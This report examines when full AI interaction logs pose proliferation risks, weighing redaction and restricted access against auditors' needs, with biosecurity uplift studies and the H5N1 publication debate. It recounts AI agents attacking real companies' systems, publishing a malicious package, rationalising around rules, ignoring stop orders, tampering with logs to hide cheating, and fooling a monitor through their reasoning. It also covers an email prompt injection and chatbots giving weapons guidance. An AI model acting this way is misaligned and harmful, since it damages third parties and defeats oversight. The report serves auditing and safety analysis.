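# When Full AI Interaction Logs Become a Proliferation Risk: Auditing, Redaction and Restricted Access

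## What interaction logs record and what auditors learn from them

An interaction log is the stored record of one or more sessions with an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It records users' requests, the system's answers and any outside tools the system used. Some companies also keep the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Developers use these logs to fix faults and catch misuse. Regulators, outside researchers and people harmed by an AI system may also want to read them, because a log is often the best evidence of how the system behaved.

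An interaction log can itself be dangerous. If an AI system broke into a company's network or helped someone design a pathogen, a complete log of the episode contains every step of the break-in or the design, and everyone who receives a copy gets those steps too. The spread of a dangerous capability to people or systems that lacked it is called *proliferation*. Deciding how much of a log to show, and to whom, is therefore a matter of security as well as openness.

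AI agents have made the need for interaction logs more pressing. These systems carry out tasks by themselves, running commands, browsing websites or sending messages. In 2026, agents being tested at several companies broke into the computers of real organisations, and the logs of those runs became the main evidence of why they did so.

### The parts of a log

In a hypothetical case, a bakery owner gives an AI agent a *prompt* asking it to find out why the shop's website rejects orders and telling it not to touch customer records. In its written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, the agent says that the orders table looks damaged and that the quickest repair is to delete it and start again. It notes that the table contains customers' names, but decides that the owner was probably thinking of the address book. The agent then makes a *tool call*, a command to delete the table, and the database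 returns a *tool result* confirming that 4,212 rows are gone. The agent's final *answer* to the owner is that the website accepts orders again.

The owner sees only the answer, which is true. The tool call and its result show that the bakery has lost four thousand orders. The chain of thought shows an investigator that the agent considered the owner's rule and argued its way around it. Without that record, a mistake and a rationalised breach can look identical, but they need different fixes.

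A *transcript* is the readable record of a single session. A transcript that shows each action an agent took and the result is also an *agent trace*. A log may hold one transcript or hundreds of millions. In an *audit*, someone who did not produce these records examines them to check a claim, such as that an agent never accesses customer records, or to explain an event.

### Four reasons to withhold a log

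Companies have four quite different reasons for keeping a log back, and they are worth separating because the remedies differ.

First, logs can contain dangerous content. A trace in which an agent finds a flaw in a widely used program is *dual-use*, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. The program's maker can use it to repair the flaw, and a criminal can use it to exploit the flaw. Such a trace is also an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The severity of the hazard depends on *uplift*, which is how much more likely a reader is to cause harm with the log than without it. A transcript that repeats a school textbook gives almost no uplift.

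Logs can also expose private information. The bakery's trace might include customers' names and orders, and a log of ordinary chatbot use can include what users confess about their health or marriages. A full log can reveal trade secrets, such as the standing instructions that a developer gives its model (the *system prompt*) and the workings of the software around it. A log may also endanger third parties by listing their passwords or revealing weaknesses in their defences. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave this risk to third parties as its reason for withholding most of the transcripts behind the incidents described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

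A company can change a leaked password within the hour, which makes that line of the log harmless. Removing names often protects privacy, though not always, and trade secrets tend to lose their value as products age. But a working method for making a weapon may stay useful for decades, and it cannot be withdrawn once it leaks. Some reasons for withholding material also deserve more deference from outsiders than others. A company that cites danger may be protecting its reputation or its product, and a reader who cannot see the log has no way to tell. It seems fair to ask for a reason for each withheld passage rather than accept one reason for the whole file.

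This report uses four terms for safeguards. *Redaction* means removing or generalising parts of a record before sharing it. *Tiered access* gives readers different versions of the record according to need and trust. In *escrow*, a third party holds the record or its decryption key and releases it only under agreed conditions. A *commitment* is a short code that the record's owner publishes in advance so that others can later check that nobody altered the sealed record.

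### What investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the most detailed answer to how much of a log an investigator needs. Its approach draws on aviation and other fields that have long investigated accidents. The paper sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors are design choices, such as training data or a badly written system prompt. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden hostile instructions. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted, though the paper uses the term without claiming that agents think as people do.

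Each group needs different evidence, so Ezell and colleagues ask for more than the transcript. They also distinguish what an incident report should include from what developers should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Kind of record | What goes in the incident report | What developers keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | A redacted copy, or the relevant parts that reveal nothing sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and of each component around it, with times and anonymised identifiers |
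| System | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, harmless settings such as the random seed | Training and evaluation documents, and a list of changes for each version; in severe cases, access to the model itself |
| Tools | Each tool's name and version, and what it lets an agent do | What the agent did with the tool, what came back, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after |

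The scheme is already a form of tiered access: a thinner version for most readers, and a complete one in reserve.

In 2025 security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give away a user's confidential data. Microsoft fixed the fault, and public notices described it. But Ezell and colleagues point out that it is unclear from the notices whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's, or recognized that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. A fix for one of these faults may not fix the other. To find out which occurred, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the chain of thought and the record of what Microsoft changed.

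Even a complete transcript doesn't record who made the decisions behind the system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's reviewers need to know which version of the chatbot was running that day, with which settings, and who had approved it. In many organisations, those facts are scattered across configuration files and email threads, if they were recorded at all. The paper proposes an *audit trail*, a dated, tamper-evident record that ties each technical change to the person who authorised it. For the bakery, such a trail would show who had given the agent permission to delete tables.

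### Anthropic's four incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic published a reading of a set of transcripts, and in September it withdrew an important part of that reading. This makes the company's disclosures the best available test of whether a careful summary would serve most readers as well as the log, and more safely.

The transcripts came from capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside firm, in which a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

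In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into and extracted data from a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down on schedule. While looking for it, the model got into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried seven more times during the run and also took over a third party's machine.

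(A further case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is separate from these four. It is the subject of Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).)

In July Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the models' own tendencies. It reasoned that the models had been told there was no internet access, and their chains of thought mostly treated what they encountered as part of the exercise, so they attacked real companies believing the targets were simulated. The company also took some comfort from the fact that the research model, its newest, had stopped without prompting. It called this consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but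 warned that three uncontrolled incidents could not establish it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published about six weeks later, reached a different conclusion. The company now saw two forms of misalignment. The models showed biased reasoning, reading evidence selectively in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even where that could do harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said it believed.

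Two kinds of analysis changed the interpretation of the Mythos 5 transcript. In the first, Anthropic showed each tool result, without the surrounding context, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. In the original chain of thought, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real at about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the signs, but during the run it mostly explained them away.

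The second was a set of reruns, in which researchers cut the transcript at a chosen point, changed what came just before, and let the model continue from there many times. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, they inserted signs that the network was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted area stayed at about 45%. If the model had been attacking because it falsely believed the target wasn't real, that second share should have fallen. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped uploads by the original route, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

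The good news from July was that the research model had backed off after recognising a real company, but that restraint may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the model from the point of recognition, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real and assumed that it had permission. A notice forbidding access, placed in the output of the company's system, cut its rate of action against the target from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

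Readers of the July post could not run any of these tests. The post was candid, and it even quoted Mythos 5's remark that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but readers could only agree or disagree with Anthropic's interpretation. Haste may explain some of the post's shortcomings, since Anthropic had begun its review only a week before publishing. But any summary can be distorted by its writer's haste or self-interest, and only someone who has the transcript can correct the distortion. Reruns need an especially complete transcript, because the model reads everything up to the chosen point as its own past, and any redaction there may change what it does next.

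Rerunning a logged interaction also requires access to the model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposes letting outside experts run the models involved in the worst incidents and analyse their training data. The September findings strengthen the case for this because they have so far rested mainly on Anthropic's examination of its own product. Anthropic also acknowledges weaknesses in the reruns, since another model simulated some of the tool results and a model that resumes a transcript partway through may simply continue the misconduct already in it.

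The July review used an AI agent to search 141,006 runs for incidents. It missed a group of transcripts that also had internet access, including those of the Opus 4.6 incident. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR, and Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

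### What users share in public

Like companies, users have transcripts, and they post screenshots of odd or alarming behaviour. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, investigated what an outsider could learn from those screenshots alone in *Scheming in the wild*. They studied both scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers do not share, and lesser behaviours that might lead to it.

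The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from X that mentioned AI along with some sign of trouble or surprise and contained either an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap AI model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Because the model was told to keep anything doubtful, these are better understood as posts that might contain a transcript, although the researchers call them transcripts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. A score of 5 meant clear evidence for which a mundane explanation was less plausible than scheming or something close to it. Merging reports of the same event reduced the 895 posts that scored 5 or above to 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

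Most were modest. Of the 698, 516 scored exactly 5, only one reached 8 and none reached 9. In the case that scored 8, an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python library, and published a blog post attacking a volunteer maintainer by name after he turned it down. In other cases, an agent bulk-deleted a user's email despite repeated orders to stop, and another pretended for seven hours to be a different, more capable model.

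The monthly count of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts passing the first filter grew by a factor of 1.7. Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not conclude that bad behaviour increased, since more people were using agents by the end and reporting habits may have changed. Nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident, so nobody can calculate a rate from these figures. On a test set of 52 posts, Opus 4.6 agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. This suggests the scoring was reasonable, but the sample is small, and a well-made fake screenshot could fool both people and the model. Many of the incidents could also be plain incompetence, a possibility Shaffer Shane and colleagues discuss at length.

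Public sharing can prove that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, but it reveals little that users failed to notice, which is a problem for a study of covert behaviour. Employees bound by confidentiality also rarely post. Still, the collection shows that much evidence about conduct can circulate without including dangerous instructions. The deleted inbox case, for example, needs no redaction for public safety. Redaction is harder in cases like the PyPI attack, where the conduct under investigation and the dangerous method are the same sequence of steps.

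### Where logs fall short

Developers offer certain business customers *zero data retention*, under which they do not store prompts and answers by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest strict conditions on who qualifies. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on a newer arrangement that combines zero retention with automated monitoring for misuse. The monitoring may well catch a criminal customer in the act, but it cannot replace a record that someone can reread when the first interpretation turns out to be wrong. Other logs are deleted after a set period. In 2025 Anthropic's default for business customers was to delete inputs and outputs after 30 days, which is shorter than the interval between its July and September accounts.

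An existing log may not be intact. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs to hide their cheating from an automated scorer.

The chain of thought is the most readable part of a trace and the easiest to believe, but it does not always reflect what produced the model's actions. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, an AI model that looks for sabotage and reckless conduct, over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged around 1% of the actions with the chain of thought included and about 50% with it removed. Mythos 5's repeated remarks that everything was simulated had evidently led the monitor to treat it that way too.

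Auditors should still consider written reasoning. In the research model's transcript, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had remarked in its reasoning on the harm it was doing. It did not flag the commands and results alone. An auditor who receives only one version of the transcripts, with or without the reasoning, will miss one of the two incidents, and reading both versions separately takes little extra work.

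No human staff can read 9.2 million transcripts. Even the short outside investigation at OpenAI involved more than a thousand, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group that took part, notes that OpenAI gave the investigators unusually generous use of its models so they could get through them quickly. Most large audits now use AI readers, whose mistakes carry over into the findings. Anthropic's staff designed their own automated graders and read what these flagged, but could not check every output themselves. They put most trust in comparisons, such as reruns with and without an added warning, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient in both conditions will still show the difference between them. A single rate from a single grader, such as the share of actions in which a model admitted that its target was real, deserves more caution.

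## How a shared log passes on a dangerous capability

Suppose a locksmith asks an AI agent to find a way into one model of electronic safe, because a client has died without leaving the code. The agent tries forty approaches over a weekend. Thirty-nine fail, and the fortieth opens the safe in under a minute. The log holds the method that worked, the ones that failed, and the agent's reasoning about all of them.

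A burglar who gets hold of this log could copy the answer, follow the steps, have another agent follow them, or train a model on them. Each route requires the burglar to have different things already, and the route also affects how much good the locksmith can do by deleting the log later.

### Copying an answer

People can use an answer copied from a log without understanding it, but they still need everything the answer leaves out. If the last line of a log gives the combination to a safe, a burglar may need little more than that line and some time alone with the safe. Making a biological weapon also requires materials, equipment, practical skill and enough knowledge to notice errors in the log, which AI systems tend to state as confidently as everything else.

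Deleting the log stops new readers from finding the answer, but it doesn't affect people who have already saved it, and a short answer is easy to screenshot or memorize. If the system records who opened the file, the owner can at least find out who may have the answer. Deletion is effective when only four known colleagues have seen the log, but it is close to useless once the log has been on a public website for a week.

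### Following a sequence that works

The log of a long run shows how a method should work, as a textbook does, but also what went wrong, what each failure looked like and which change fixed it. A reader can therefore start from the fortieth attempt instead of the first, which saves a burglar a weekend and could save months in laboratory science.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) measures how well AI models plan molecular cloning, the routine work of cutting and joining pieces of DNA. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that required it to develop a protocol. Given ten attempts at each of the 50 tasks, it solved 36 at least once. But repeated attempts are of limited use to someone who cannot tell which one succeeded, as *BenchBench-Cloning* points out. These results suggest that a trace ending in a confirmed success can be more useful to a misuser than access to the model that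 produced it, because the trace shows which attempt to copy.

Someone still has to carry out the steps. Researchers call the skills that people struggle to write down *tacit knowledge*, and many regard it as the main barrier between a written protocol and a weapon. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid) in days with supervision and weeks without. Learning to run a whole protocol in order, or to spot common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to other equipment takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

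A log could give readers some of the judgement that takes years to acquire, provided their own attempts fail in the ways the log describes. It cannot teach them manual skills such as pipetting.

Deleting a long log is more useful than deleting a short answer because few people can memorise a long log. Someone who reads three hundred pages once, on a supervised screen, will remember only the gist. A method can also stop working, as when a safe's manufacturer fixes the flaw that let people open it.

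### Turning a trace into instructions for another agent

An attacker doesn't have to read the log themselves. Many AI agents can load a *skill file*, a package of instructions and small programs for a particular kind of job. A second AI model can write such a file from someone else's logs by picking out the tools, settings and checks that led to success and leaving out details specific to the original case. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) tested several versions of this on specialised professional tasks and found that raw logs passed on 44.7–67.1% of the benefit that agents got from the private skill files used to produce those logs.

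The recipient needs a capable agent, the tools the logged agent used, and a model that will do the job without refusing. Expertise matters less, because the agent supplies much of it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that agents can increasingly do some biological design work by themselves, which opens it to a wider range of people. A human must still do the physical part of most dangerous biology, but this is starting to change. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes BioMARS, a system in which AI agents write a protocol, translate it into commands for a two-armed robot and grow cells about as well as a person working by hand.

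Deleting a log works only if it happens before the log is converted into a skill file. The skill file is a new document with different wording, so it remains after the log is deleted, and a search for copies of the log will not find it.

### Training another model on the logs

A developer can also *fine-tune* a model on a set of traces, adjusting its internal settings, or *weights*, until it behaves more like the agent that produced them. This requires weights the developer is free to change, suitable computers, some engineering skill and usually many traces, so a single leaked transcript matters less here than a leaked archive. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on released traces to test whether the training left a detectable mark on the models' behaviour, but their figures for transferred benefit come from the methods that needed no training.

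A shared log can also pass on a dangerous capability by accident. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, and that text may include logs posted on public pages.

Once a model has been trained on the log, deleting the log doesn't change the model. The developer would have to go back to an earlier version or try to train the capability out, and nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded. Deleting the log early still keeps it out of models that developers have yet to train. This route is unusual because people who use the finished model may benefit from a log they have never seen, so counting the log's readers will understate its reach.

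### The New York Times transcripts

The public dispute over dangerous transcripts has mostly been about the simplest of these routes, in which someone copies a chatbot's answer. Its main source is *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, an April 2026 New York Times investigation. Biosecurity experts, some of them hired by AI companies to test their products, gave the newspaper more than a dozen chatbot conversations. According to the newspaper, these describe how to buy raw genetic material, turn it into a weapon and release it in public places, and some include ideas for avoiding detection.

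David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who has advised the US government on biological threats, was testing an unreleased chatbot for its maker. The chatbot explained how to modify a notorious pathogen so that known treatments would fail. It then identified a security lapse in a large public transport system and set out a plan to cause as many casualties as possible with little chance of capture. Relman said it answered questions he had not thought to ask. He asked the newspaper to withhold the pathogen's name and other specifics in case they inspired an attack, and a confidentiality agreement kept him from naming the chatbot. After his tests, the company added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient.

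Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave journalists his conversations with three chatbots. OpenAI's ChatGPT explained how a weather balloon could spread biological material over an American city. Google's Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to the cattle or pork industry, and Anthropic's Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin adapted from a cancer drug. Esvelt judged other chats too dangerous to share even with the journalists.

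A third scientist, who requested anonymity, asked Google's Deep Research tool for a step-by-step protocol for a virus that once caused a pandemic. The tool returned 8,000 words. The scientist thought the text contained errors but could still have considerably helped someone with bad intentions.

The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposals for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who used to work in one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, thought that logistical details like those about the balloon could help skilled biologists refine an attack, because they often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, worried about experienced people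 using AI. He doubted that an amateur could build a virus at all, and compared the task to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together.

All three companies replied that the chats lacked the detail a person would need to cause harm. Google added that its biologists had reviewed Esvelt's Gemini chats, which came from an earlier model, and found the information public and harmless. It also said that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests, including the one for the virus protocol. OpenAI said that the balloon example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished plausible-sounding text from what a person would need to act on it. Claude had designed the toxin to sterilise rodents, and she disagreed with Esvelt's claim that a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily.

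The same reply came up in a criminal case. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat had arrested a physician and accused him of plotting an attack for the Islamic State group and trying to extract the poison ricin. A lead investigator told the newspaper that the man had consulted ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information that was already accessible online. Google said it knew too little to comment.

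Readers of the article cannot judge who is right, because they have only descriptions and a few short extracts, while the seven experts had the transcripts. No one in the dispute is entirely disinterested either. The companies are defending their products, Esvelt has warned about synthetic biology for years and has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright.

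### Testing the companies' replies

Whether the information in a log was already public is a separate question from whether anyone could act on it. Researchers can test the first by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet, and the second by measuring whether people with AI get further at the real task. Several studies published since 2025 do one or both, but all of them measure help from a live chatbot. A finished log cannot answer follow-up questions, but it may contain a method that someone has already confirmed, so its effect could be smaller or larger than the effects those studies measured.

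The claim that the text was public is weak for work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on difficult problems from eight sets of tests. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and most of them did one long computing task, either with AI or without it. Everyone could search the internet, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

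The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). With AI, they also beat experts working without it on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. People with a search engine mostly failed to find the answers or put them together, though the answers may well have been online.

These results call for caution because the participants knew which condition they were in, a few found some of the questions online, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so some of the novices' success came from passing on a correct answer. Passing on an answer is weak evidence of understanding, but someone copying from a log would do the same.

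Drafting a plan brings someone closer to acting. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could also use Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Each group had only eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), and a better plan may still fail in a laboratory.

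### Novices in the laboratory

Laboratory work gives more support to the companies' other claim, that nobody could act on the text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, run through the research organisation Active Site. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from mid-2025. The developers' safety filters were off, so refusals cannot explain the results.

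Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They practised pipetting, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a type of virus that researchers use in gene therapy, and measured RNA. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocol or teacher.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction. AI users did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without AI, and they reached that goal about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into smaller stages, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages. Pooling the results, they estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success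 at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined the AI transcripts and notebooks that the trial had kept from its participants. It complicates the view, which many people took these results to prove, that hands-on skill was the obstacle. The analysis looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection before doing any bench work. They could solve that problem entirely on a computer.

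Of the 60 AI users who requested materials, only 29 could have succeeded at the bench. According to the notebooks, 27 used a wrong combination of pieces in their final attempt, and four more chose the right pieces but the wrong method of joining them. Twelve of the 29 made the correct product, a rate of 41%. The original analysis implied a rate of 21% because it counted 56 users as having asked for the right materials, although many had ordered wrong pieces as well. This made the users' lab work seem to be at fault. The AI models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

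The people with the wrong pieces might have failed in the lab anyway, so 41% is an optimistic estimate for the models. Still, a log of a successful run would contain the correct choice, and all 60 participants could have started from it.

The Active Site trial offers some reassurance, since mid-2025 chatbots did not turn many beginners into virologists in eight weeks. But a few beginners completed the core tasks with only the internet and a well-stocked laboratory, which fits the argument of Jia and colleagues that inexperience is a weaker barrier than it looks. An earlier Anthropic pilot, with only eight people and simpler protocols, found no benefit from AI, but everyone did well, including those without it.

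### Help for skilled people

A trained biologist already has most of what a beginner lacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts from neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Speed alone can still make a specialist more dangerous. GovAI notes that expert users can have agents test and refine far more designs than before.

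Evidence about this group is thinner and comes largely from developers. In April 2026, Anthropic had experts probe Claude Mythos Preview and ran a trial in which participants wrote a virology protocol with AI help. In the published notes on those evaluations, *Claude Mythos Preview*, the experts' median rating of the model's uplift was 2 on a scale up to 4, and none chose the top rating. Participants who used the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Section 2* of the notes, nobody produced a complete protocol. These results show that one model improved on another in a written exercise, but not how much either would help in a laboratory.

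By June 2026 Anthropic thought that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to make novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. MCNAIR reviewed the equivalent decision for the later Mythos 5.1 and urged the company to run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

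*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in which scientists used Claude for work that could have helped develop biological weapons. Such work is often dual-use, and the cases alone do not establish that anyone meant harm.

The companies' replies are therefore only partly convincing. There is decent evidence that beginners could not act on the text alone, at least with 2025 models. But Kuhn and Palacios were chiefly worried about experienced people, and trials with beginners cannot settle that concern. The claim that the information was public is also weaker now. Anthropic said that its newer model, Fable 5, could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Esvelt's transcripts came from older models, so this does not prove that they were dangerous, but nobody should assume that a log from a 2026 model only repeats what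 a search engine would find.

### Estimating the added harm

A simple formula helps to compare ways of sharing a log:

**added expected harm = misusers reached × increase in their chance of success × harm if they succeed**

Here *expected* harm means the average harm over many similar decisions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one reader in a million would try to misuse a log, that the log raises this person's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people.

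| Way of sharing | Misusers reached, on average | Increase in chance of success | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published to a million readers | 1 | 0.1 percentage points | 10 |
| Shown to 20 vetted readers | 0.00002 | 0.1 percentage points | 0.0002 |
| Added by a 1% chance that the vetted copy leaks to the million | 0.01 | 0.1 percentage points | 0.1 |
| Published, but nine in ten misusers would have found the text anyway | 1 | 0.01 percentage points, on average | 1 |

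Restricting the log to 20 people cuts expected deaths from 10 to about 0.1, and the possible leak contributes 500 times as much to that remainder as the readers themselves. To make the two equal, the log's owner would have to reduce the chance of a leak to one in 50,000. In the table, vetted readers are assumed to be as likely as the public to misuse the log. The true rate would be lower if the vetting works, or higher if someone applies in order to steal the file. Even if misusers were a hundred times as common among the 20, they would add only 0.02 expected deaths. The owner should therefore worry at least as much about where copies of the file can go as about who reads it.

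The increase in the chance of success is the hardest number to estimate. Hong and colleagues' estimate, a factor of 1.4, matches the example's increase of 0.1 percentage points if the misuser's chance without help was 0.25%. Applying their full interval to the same starting chance gives a range from about 6 fewer deaths to 40 more. That range doesn't account for the differences between a chatbot and a log, or between routine laboratory tasks and an attack.

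An average can also hide a much larger increase among a few skilled misusers. If nine in ten misusers are beginners whose chances rise by 0.01 percentage points, and the tenth is skilled and gains 0.5 points, publication adds 5.9 expected deaths, 5 of them caused by the skilled minority. A company that tests its logs only on beginners would miss most of the danger.

If everyone who would misuse a log would have found the same text without it, publishing the log adds no expected harm, and withholding it only deprives auditors of evidence. The argument that the information is "already public" therefore deserves serious consideration, but only if the whole method is public. Even if forty ways to open a safe were all described on hobbyists' forums, a burglar would still learn from the log which one works.

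A company that wants others to believe the reply could let them check it. It could give an independent reviewer the passage and ask someone with similar training to assemble the same information without it, using an ordinary search engine, in a fixed number of days. The control groups in uplift trials already do something close to this.

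## How biology and computer security decided what to publish

Biologists and computer security researchers were arguing over what to do with true but dangerous information long before AI companies had to. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually warns its maker and then publishes. Biologists publish almost everything, and on the few occasions when they have tried to withhold a method, they have struggled to decide who should still receive it.

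### The bird flu papers

In September 2011, at a conference in Malta, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier described how his group had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human flu. H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group, working in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result with less virulent strains. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

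The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee, to review both papers. Its advice did not legally bind the journals, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general findings without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), board members called this "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences".

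The advice amounted to tiered access, in which the public would learn that H5N1 could adapt to mammals and researchers with a good reason would get the details separately. Both journals agreed, but *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that *Science* first wanted a written plan from the US government for supplying the details to every responsible scientist who needed them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers paused this kind of work for 60 days to allow discussion.

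### Why nobody could share the missing methods

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted papers under tight security. The group concluded that redaction was not workable for these two papers and that full publication would be better for public health. According to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, two participants did not support full publication: Paul Keim, chair of the US board, and Anthony Fauci, head of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases.

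The details were most useful to laboratories in many countries that watch for dangerous changes in circulating flu viruses. Sharing the details only with them would have required someone to decide which laboratories qualified, send them the methods securely and make sure the methods stayed confidential. No organisation had rules for doing this, and Kenneth Berns, a member of the US board, told Holtcamp that no agency was willing to take it on.

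While the papers were on hold, US and Dutch export controls took effect and made sharing them even harder. WGBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) reports that when the US board met again, it needed special licences from both governments before the foreign experts at the meeting could read the new versions. The experts got paper copies and had to hand them back. A surveillance laboratory in Egypt or Vietnam would probably have found it no easier to get access.

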